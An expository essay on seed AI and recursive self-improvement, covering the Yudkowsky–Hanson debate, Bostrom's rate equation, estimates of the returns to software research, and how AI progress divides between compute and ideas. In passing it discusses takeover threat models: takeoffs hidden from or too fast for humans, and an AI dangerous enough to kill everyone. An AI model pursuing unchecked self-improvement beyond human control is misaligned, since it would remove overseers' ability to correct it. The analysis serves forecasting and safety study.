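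He compared the planning to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted the designers of a Friendly AI to be cautious like the engineer and prepare for an early takeoff. He advised commercial projects with a serious chance of building superhuman AI to add each structural safeguard one step before they needed it, and suggested that his own institute work two or more steps ahead. However, he was not sure that any programming or training would survive the takeoff if the system was stupid enough when it began.

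### Could anyone see it happen?

Bostrom doubted that the path to AI offered good milestones. Researchers trying to copy a human brain into a computer could copy an insect's brain first, and success would tell them a good deal about how far they had to go. But AI research "may feature no such obvious milestone". Researchers could seem hopelessly lost until an unexpected breakthrough showed that they were a few steps from the goal.

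Outsiders might notice a takeoff under way, depending on its speed. If it took decades, news of it would have plenty of time to spread. If it took months or years, a company or a government could keep it secret, although intelligence agencies might be watching the most promising projects. If it took minutes, hours or days, hardly anyone would hear of it in time to react.

Even the developers might not notice that the milestone is near. Bostrom imagines an AI that combines a set of specialised techniques with a general reasoner and always uses whichever gives the better answer. While the general reasoner is weaker, improving it does not change the system's results, so the system appears to have stalled. When the general reasoner overtakes the specialised techniques, performance suddenly starts to climb, although the developers are working no harder than before.

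The crossover is also hard to measure from inside. In the concept search example, the AI wrote the new routine, but the programmers supplied the measure of success and later had to correct it. Any figure for the AI's share of the work depends on how much credit the programmers deserve for that measure. A clean test of independence would be to remove the programmers and see whether the AI keeps improving, but as with Cotra's similar milestone, nobody would run it while the programmers were still useful.

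### A point or a slope?

After Yudkowsky posted extracts from his page to a mailing list as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why a seed AI should grow so differently from everything else that had grown more intelligent. Hanson argued that people make the easy improvements first, leaving harder ones that cancel much of the benefit of becoming cleverer. He also argued that big, easy improvements are rare, and that most growth comes from many small ones across the whole economy.

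Yudkowsky replied that a seed AI would go through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either makes the next one possible or does not. A snap might happen slowly enough for people to watch, but it would still be a snap. He rejected the comparison with human progress because evolution improves people from outside, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He also disputed Hanson's account of history, citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and an AI field that had produced a few big successes among many failures. He relied mainly on a mental model of a program that did not exist, writing "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

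Yudkowsky's threshold does exist in the arithmetic, but the effects of improvements would grow a good deal before an AI reached it. If each improvement is worth half the one before, the total levels off at about twice the value of the first, as in the example used to test Good's argument. If the fraction is 90 per cent, the total levels off at ten times the first improvement, and if it is 99 per cent, at a hundred times. The total grows without limit only when the fraction reaches 100 per cent. If the fraction rose gradually, the programmers would see their improvements have larger and larger effects, which would give them some warning. A sudden change would require the fraction to jump, as Yudkowsky thought it would when the AI understood its own architecture. In 2002 he was less definite, writing that "we have no idea" where the point of open-ended self-improvement lies or how fast progress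 would be beyond it.

The crossover, when an AI begins to do more than half the work of improving itself, is a gradual change unless something else makes it abrupt. Bostrom treats it as the start of a new phase of growth, in which any gain in the system's ability brings a proportional gain in the effort going into improving it, but the gain is fully proportional only when the AI does almost all the work. When the AI does 45 per cent of the work, doubling its output raises the total by 45 per cent, and when it does 55 per cent, the same doubling raises the total by 55 per cent.

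### Danger before self-improvement

In the original picture, a seed AI improves itself before it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Soares and Bensinger no longer assume this order in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), which presents the views of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Soares writes that the big change of the previous decade was learning that people might stumble into an AI able to "do crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement".

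The reason is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding of how it works. Soares thinks it was reasonable in 2003 to expect that people would have to understand intelligence to build it, and that a machine built on such understanding could go on to improve itself. The first general AI may instead be so complicated and messy that it cannot work out how to improve itself, though it might still understand nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone. In that case, a forecaster who expected danger only after an AI took over its own development would have waited too long.

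Soares still maintains that a sufficiently intelligent AI will improve rapidly until it is far beyond humans, and that recursive self-improvement is a correct reason to believe so. Soares also sees "a decent chance" that self-improvement matters early, because the first general reasoners might gain a great deal from working on their own architecture. Soares cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human players at board games, as evidence that AI can far exceed people. AlphaZero does support that claim, but it is not evidence that a machine can improve its own design, because it learned by playing against itself under a training program that people wrote.

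Soares also plays down how much the institute had counted on a seed AI. He says seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, but that the institute talked about self-improvement mainly to answer people who thought machines could not get far beyond humans or would not change the pace of growth. A commenter on the post objects that the institute intended to build one, citing its website from about 2006. Yudkowsky's own description from 2001 supports the commenter. He wrote that the institute's stated goal was to deliberately create a seed AI that could surpass humans.

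## The argument for runaway improvement through software alone

The expectation that a seed AI could leave humans behind rests on four premises:

1. The AI can improve its own code.
2. Better code makes it a better programmer.
3. Each gain brings enough further gains within reach to keep the process going.
4. All this can happen on the hardware the AI already has.

The premise about further gains is the proportionality thesis applied to code. The premise about hardware matters for speed, because the process can run away within months only if the AI doesn't have to wait for more chips.

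Yudkowsky had a programmed AI in mind, but the argument also covers trained AI if "code" includes more than the program's own text. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software" for nearly everything in AI development except the hardware, including training methods, data, the structure of the network and the scaffold. A trained AI can therefore improve its software without understanding any of its weights, by writing a better training program for its successor. AI systems already do some of this work. They write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

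### Weak and strong self-improvement

An optimizing compiler is a simple counterexample to the premise that better code makes a better programmer. Compiling itself makes it faster, but only once. If this cuts the time it needs to translate its own source code from 60 seconds to 20, it still can't use the 40 seconds saved to look for an optimization rule that its authors missed.

Yudkowsky called self-improvement strong only if it changes the improver itself, so he counted human culture as weak. When a reader objected in 2008 that brains do change, since they grow new cells throughout life, Yudkowsky replied that the rules by which a brain rewires itself stay constant. Another reader asked about people who edit the genes that build their brains. Yudkowsky expected slow returns from this, because nobody understands well how genes affect brains and each round would take about eighteen years.

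A compiler that compiles itself can become faster, but the rules that determine which improvements it can find stay the same. To keep improving, the system has to find better rules or at least use the extra speed for a longer search.

Being able to change the rules is not enough either. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, but its progress still stalled. Hall notes that critics of self-improving AI cite Eurisko and its predecessor AM more than any other programs, although they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

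### Is there a level without a ceiling?

Hall asks whether a program that reaches some level of ability can improve itself without limit, and calls this level "universality". The term comes from computer science, where any machine above a fairly low threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. If learning has a similar threshold, Eurisko may have failed only because it did not reach it.

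Animals are evidence against such a threshold. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Humans may have a ceiling too, though a higher one. Even if people build an AI equal to themselves, neither they nor the AI would necessarily be able to build a better one. A second argument is that every learner starts with some assumptions about what it is likely to find. Stronger assumptions make it learn faster but restrict what it can learn, so a learner fast enough to be useful may always be limited.

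Hall's best argument on the other side is that the scientific community has no apparent limit to what it can learn. A single scientist forgets things, gets set in a way of thinking and dies, but the community replaces its members and occasionally its basic theories. A machine that imitated the whole community would have no such limit either, and anyone who can build one artificial scientist can build many. Hall concludes that universality is possible, but that the average person may be slightly below it. Runaway improvement would then require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so Hall expected a slower takeoff than others did.

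This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't support the premise that each gain leads to enough new ones. Science is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, so its history shows only that learning can continue indefinitely, perhaps at a falling rate, while the learners stay much the same.

Two of Hall's reasons for expecting delay also look weak now. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first jobs that AI did well. A community of AIs would also be easy to assemble. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

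### The ladder

The premise about further gains is easier to examine if the possible improvements are ranked by difficulty. An AI can make improvements up to a level of difficulty that depends on its ability, and each one it makes adds to its ability.

Suppose an AI has an ability of 100 points and every improvement adds 5. The first improvement requires an ability of 100, the next 104, then 108 and 112. The AI makes all four and reaches 120 points. If the fifth requires 116, it can keep improving. If the fifth requires 125, it is stuck, even if the requirements after that are close together. One 5-point improvement from the programmers would then let it make the fifth, and might start a long series of further improvements. Yudkowsky described this pattern of snaps and bottlenecks to Hanson, who doubted that any system has many big improvements available.

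In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky went further, arguing that a process good at improving other processes, if turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (suddenly explode). He thought steady progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely, because a loop magnifies small differences. If each gain produces a little less than the next one requires, progress dies out, and if it produces a little more, progress explodes. Progress would stay steady only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

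One reader objected that the argument is convincing only if nothing in the process counteracts growth as it speeds up. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns and suggested one himself, that bureaucracies add rules that slow an economy when it is doing well. He thought an AI would not face such obstacles because they come from human stupidity and conflicting incentives.

The ladder is too strict in treating each improvement as either within reach or out of reach. Researchers can often find a hard improvement if they have more time or more colleagues. In that case, a wide gap slows the AI down but doesn't stop it for good, and its progress depends on how fast the effort needed for each improvement grows compared with the AI's capacity for research.

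### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimization power is 100 units a year and recalcitrance is 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a year.

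If the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, the pace of improvement depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the AI's effort and the effort needed for each unit of gain double together, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

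The equation can't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance, and neither recalcitrance nor intelligence has an agreed unit. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking to create bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He drew evidence partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over millions of years, and he argued that natural selection would have stopped favouring larger brains if the returns had fallen off sharply. But the hardware was growing in that case, so it is weak evidence about improvement on fixed hardware. Yudkowsky treated the question as open and proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that people could test the curves against history.

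### Returns to software research

Economists and AI researchers have since done something like this with a number called *r*, the returns to software research. They avoid the problem of units by measuring software instead of intelligence. If new software lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the same AI, they say the software has doubled. Eth and Davidson also count a gain in ability as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

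The other quantity is cumulative research effort, all the work researchers have ever put into the field. The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when this total doubles once. If *S* is software efficiency and *C* is cumulative effort, *S* is proportional to *C* to the power *r*.

Once AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the effect on speed follows in four steps:

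1. To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *C* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before it.
3. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work per day.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before it.

At *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so the pace stays constant. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days.

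| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.38 times | 2 times | 1.78 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.19 times | the same | 0.89 times |
| Second doubling | 119 days | 100 days | 89 days |
| Tenth doubling | 476 days | 100 days | 35 days |
| Time for twenty doublings (a millionfold gain) | 45 years | 5.5 years | 2.3 years |

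Research gets harder in all three columns. Even at *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 78 per cent more work than the last. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore counts against the argument only if it outpaces the growth of the AI workforce.

If the 1.2 column continued forever, the doublings would come faster and faster, and software would become infinitely efficient after about 917 days. No real system can do this. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to travel through a chip, and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. So *r* must eventually fall, and progress slows once it drops below 1.

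Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *E* is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ measures how well research works in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less if they duplicate one another's work. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β) and rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

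The four steps assume that no work is duplicated. Duplication brings every case closer to a constant pace. If λ is one half, a doubling at *r* = 1.2 takes 0.94 times as long as the previous one, instead of 0.89.

### Neither a flatline nor an explosion

Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires a coincidence, because *r* would have to be exactly 1. But software efficiency keeps growing even when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.8 with no duplicated work, it grows roughly as the fourth power of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run.

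Progress can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a "fizzle" in which AI can already do all AI research, *r* is 0.7, and software efficiency first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about thirty times as efficient within a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth of leading AI systems from software and hardware together.

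A value of *r* above 1 also doesn't guarantee a sudden explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the example of the human population. A larger population found better ways to grow food, which fed more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years, then 140, 60 and 40. By this measure, growth accelerated for two thousand years, but for most of that time it was too slow to be called an explosion. *r* determines whether each doubling takes less time than the last, but how soon anyone notices also depends on how long the first one takes.

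Eth and Davidson also describe a brake of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for. People might put up barriers when AI progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted Covid lockdowns. This could keep growth close to a steady exponential, but only while people still controlled the process.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the human effort behind it. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much each adopted one strengthens its play. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures effort by the number of tests and converts the gain in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It estimates *r* at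 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

Their data on other kinds of software are much thinner. For each area they had a single average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added language models and found that some estimates fall above 1 and others below. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that also allows for gains in ability and for limited computing power. The newest figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and mainly concerns the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many automated researchers can run on the available chips.

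| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software on fixed hardware | none given | 0.5–2 |
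| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it. Small errors in the inputs can also change the forecast. In Tadepalli's baseline, the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the value of 1.07. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the same calculation would give about 0.8, and the forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by as much as a factor of ten.

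Several of the figures also measure something slightly different from what the argument needs. The image recognition estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that both have fallen at similar rates, and cite an OpenAI study of image recognition in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

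A more serious problem is that researchers were getting more and more chips while they made all this progress. The extra chips may explain some of it, since experiments need them too. Eth and Davidson's first estimate was 1 to 4, and they lowered it to 0.5 to 2 for this reason. They put the chance of a software explosion on fixed hardware, with no human interference, at 30 to 60 per cent.

If the central estimates for AI hold, the process would be very fast. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's values of 1.2 to 1.9 to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half after full automation, assuming no other bottlenecks.

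### More researchers or better ones

Calculations with a single *r* assume that quantity can replace quality. If better software lets the chips run twice as many copies of the same AI, these calculations treat that as doubling the research workforce. Tadepalli objects that, by this reasoning, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The ladder has the opposite fault, because its AI can never reach a high rung by adding copies.

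Tadepalli's model includes both quantity and quality. It divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. The tasks depend on one another, so doing a lot of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, an AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even if it did them instantly and at no cost. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. A software explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

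The return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. For capability, Tadepalli starts from measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length AI can manage has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only humans could do before, and attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software. These estimates give a return on capability of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This figure depends on treating a task's length as its difficulty, so a short task that needs unusual judgement would not fit the model.

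Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges describe published evidence about past progress. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the runs. This is surprising for the ladder argument, in which the danger is that an AI is not clever enough for the next step. In Tadepalli's model, the AI is more likely to become clever enough but then have too few copies to do the work.

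### Software, chip design and chip factories

Good's argument doesn't require software to do everything, since a machine that designs better machines can also design better chips. The premise that improvement can happen on existing hardware is therefore an addition to Good's argument. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues separate three loops through which AI could improve AI:

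| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and scaffolds | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

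The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. They reduce this to 3 because only part of those inputs is human thinking. They then double it to 6, since better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies, and cut it to 4 because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in robot design pushes *r* above 1, unless raw materials become too scarce.

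When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add their values of *r*. If software had an *r* of 0.8, progress through software alone would slow down, but adding a chip technology loop with an *r* of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate. They estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. An *r* below 1 for software would rule out an explosion through software alone, but a later one could still follow at the pace of chip factories.

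The software loop has its own delay if every improvement requires a new training run. At three months per run, an AI could produce only four generations a year, however good its ideas were. Eth and Davidson answer that better software can also shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months, however many runs there are. At 75 per cent, it stays under eight. But the AI has to use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training instead of building a stronger model, which makes acceleration harder to sustain. Some improvements, such as a better scaffold, need no long training run.

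Even an accelerating loop will reach a limit. Yampolskiy lists several limits in the 2015 paper on seed AI. Physics restricts how much any hardware can compute. Some problems have no general solution, however intelligent the solver. Others, such as checkers, already have a perfect solution, so more intelligence can't improve the result. These limits rule out endless improvement, but they don't show that improvement must stop near the human level.

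Davidson and colleagues guess that better software could make existing chips about ten trillion times as effective before it reached physical limits. In recent years, a jump in ability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 has required about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, so a ten-trillionfold increase would produce only about four such jumps.

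## The assumption that insight drives progress

Calculations with *r* treat every doubling of software efficiency alike, whether it comes from one deep idea or a thousand small adjustments. The original concept of a seed AI, by contrast, was based on the assumption that a few deep insights into the architecture of a mind matter more than scale, data or accumulated refinements. An insight here is a new idea about how to build intelligence that gives a large gain without a matching increase in compute or data.

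If a few insights account for most of the difference between a weak AI and a strong one, an AI that finds them could become strong quickly, alone and on the machine it already has. But if most of the difference comes from bigger training runs, more data and thousands of modest refinements, an AI with a brilliant idea would still have most of the work left to do.

### Ten insights or thousands

In his texts from 1998 to 2002, Yudkowsky mostly put design ahead of raw hardware, but he did not think a few ideas would be enough. His 1999 plan relied on many small contributions from a whole industry. The revised plan of 2000 replaced the industry with a better theory, which can work only if a shortage of ideas is what limits progress.

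Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in blog posts in late 2008 and in a live debate in 2011, and MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from a superhuman one, and that it might be only one or two. His main evidence was that humans had outcompeted other animals that had been adapting for millions of years longer, which he attributed to humans having a better architecture. He expected an AI with the right architecture to rediscover much of human knowledge without much trouble.

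Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools to improve its other tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, then described the nearest real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would speed up their own improvement. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, when it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed this, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

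Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools sped up the team's work only a little and didn't change the engineers' brains. Hanson thought the sizes of insights probably followed something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, because under a steep power law the few large insights could still add up to more than all the small ones. Neither debater said how steep it was.

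They disagreed more about content, meaning everything that people and their institutions have learned. Hanson imagined giving some humans a better brain architecture and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He expected ordinary people to keep outcompeting them, because ordinary people have a civilisation's accumulated knowledge.

### The quarrel over Cyc

Cyc, a database of facts that people write by hand, was the test case for content. Douglas Lenat started it after Eurisko. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links the entries "Bob" and "engineer" with the relation "works as". An inference engine then combines these facts in long chains of proof. By 2023 the company behind Cyc counted 25 million facts in the database.

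Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should therefore type in knowledge until a system has enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He accepted that other designs might work better than Cyc, but expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would still play chess exactly as well, but Cyc would be left with a web of relations between meaningless labels. He would grant it, at most, an understanding of the word "four" and some simple mathematical objects.

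Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and no leading AI system needs its database. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. But Hanson's more general claim has held up better. Language models take in an enormous amount of human knowledge, though in the opposite order from the one Lenat planned, because they learned to read first and got their content by reading. They also complicate Yudkowsky's test. A language model receives only numbered tokens, which are as arbitrary as random strings, and it becomes useful by learning the patterns among trillions of them.

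### What deep learning needed

The modern period of AI is usually dated to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers had been training similar networks since the 1980s, but AlexNet's makers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled roughly every six months. A year before AlexNet, Hanson had written that successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

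The AI researcher Richard Sutton generalized this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that became the standard statement of the case for scale. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation then overtook it. The essay contains no measurements. If Sutton's reading of this history is right, it counts against the carefully designed modules of a seed AI as well as against Cyc.

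Developers can also improve a system without understanding why it works. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this to an unusual feature of the field, which is that researchers train a system on the same measure they use to judge it. They can try thousands of changes and keep whatever raises the score, which doctors cannot do with treatments on patients. Performance therefore improves before there is a theory to explain it. Yudkowsky had expected the builders of a mind to need the theory first.

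Yudkowsky's best evidence came from games. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself and surpassed every earlier player. He pointed out that it did this without the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could do without human content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more possible moves than Go, started by imitating human players.

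In 2023 someone reviewed the debate and scored each prediction by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by the fifteen years since. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and in expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains. Hanson did better on the importance of compute and on how easily AI projects would share their advances. The scorer found the value of human content and the number of insights too unclear to call, and put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

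The scorer had leaned towards Hanson on insights partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, but readers contested this verdict. One answered that the main difference was compute, and bet that within three years a simple program with at most two new ideas would match GPT-4. Another thought that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented the right algorithms if they had been sent modern AI chips, but would have got a long way on the machines they already had if they had been sent only the research papers.

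Yudkowsky later said that AI had turned out even further towards his side of the debate with Hanson than he had argued, because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had described. The scorer searched the debate for a clear prediction of this kind and did not find one. Even if GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky's side, it fits poorly with the assumption that insight drives progress. If a simple network becomes general when developers make it large and train it on a lot of text, clever architecture has less left to contribute.

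He had another answer, which is harder to test. He attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not to any basic fact of computer science. On this view, the record shows only how humans make progress, and a cleverer mind might find ideas that make most of the compute unnecessary. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects a new idea to lead to a kind of AI that needs much less compute. The history of deep learning can't refute either view, but it doesn't support them.

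### Dividing progress between compute and ideas

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's performance in image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. It also cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of older fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. Progress in those fields was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, as Hanson would expect. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

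Using data on hundreds of systems, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. These totals don't show how many ideas produced the efficiency gain, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct it from individual improvements.

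They began with ablations. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind almost all language models, swapped one modern component for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy. They repeated this for other components, including those that normalise the numbers passing between layers, encode the position of each word, and adjust the weights. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, but the modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for some improvements they had not tested, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

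The scaling experiments explain most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the compute budget, from 7.9-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gives an advantage of about 77-fold, and to 2023 budgets about 350-fold.

An advantage can grow like this without anyone improving the design, because a network's error falls as a power of the compute used to train it. As an invented example, suppose the error is *C*^(−0.05) for the old design and *C*^(−0.06) for the new one, where *C* is compute, measured in units that make the two equally good at *C* = 1. The new design then needs only *C*^(5/6) units to match an old network trained with *C* units. That is 10 times less compute when *C* is a million, and 100 times less when *C* is a trillion.

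The other large contribution came from a change in how developers divide a training budget between a bigger network and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a recipe that put too much of the budget into the network. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The table compares the estimates for ideas with the growth in compute.

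| Source of progress, 2012–2023 | Factor | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | about 10,000,000 | 7.0 |
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.5 |
| Rebalancing network size and text | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The three rows for ideas multiply to a gain of about 3,400 times, and the Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale. So a few insights produced most of the gain, and Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about their number than "thousands of small insights" suggests. But neither is an insight in the sense his argument needs, because their gains came with a huge increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with a training budget of 10^16 calculations, a decade of better algorithms may be worth only a factor of 20. Better chips alone would have given a factor of about 32 over ten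 years. A seed AI on a small computer would therefore have gained more from waiting for new hardware than from all those ideas.

No one could have recognised the two big ideas by thought alone, either. The 2020 recipe was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with networks that were too small. The Transformer's advantage also looks modest at small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do harm in small networks and help in large ones. A researcher, human or artificial, who tests ideas only on small networks would discard methods of that kind, which is one reason companies use so much compute on experiments.

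The result also makes trends in algorithmic progress harder to interpret. In a series of Transformers of the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. The estimates of *r* for language models rest on trends of this kind, so part of the apparent return on research may be a return on larger compute budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to the case where AI does the research. In the extreme version, better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. A sudden leap in ideas would then have little effect until more chips were available.

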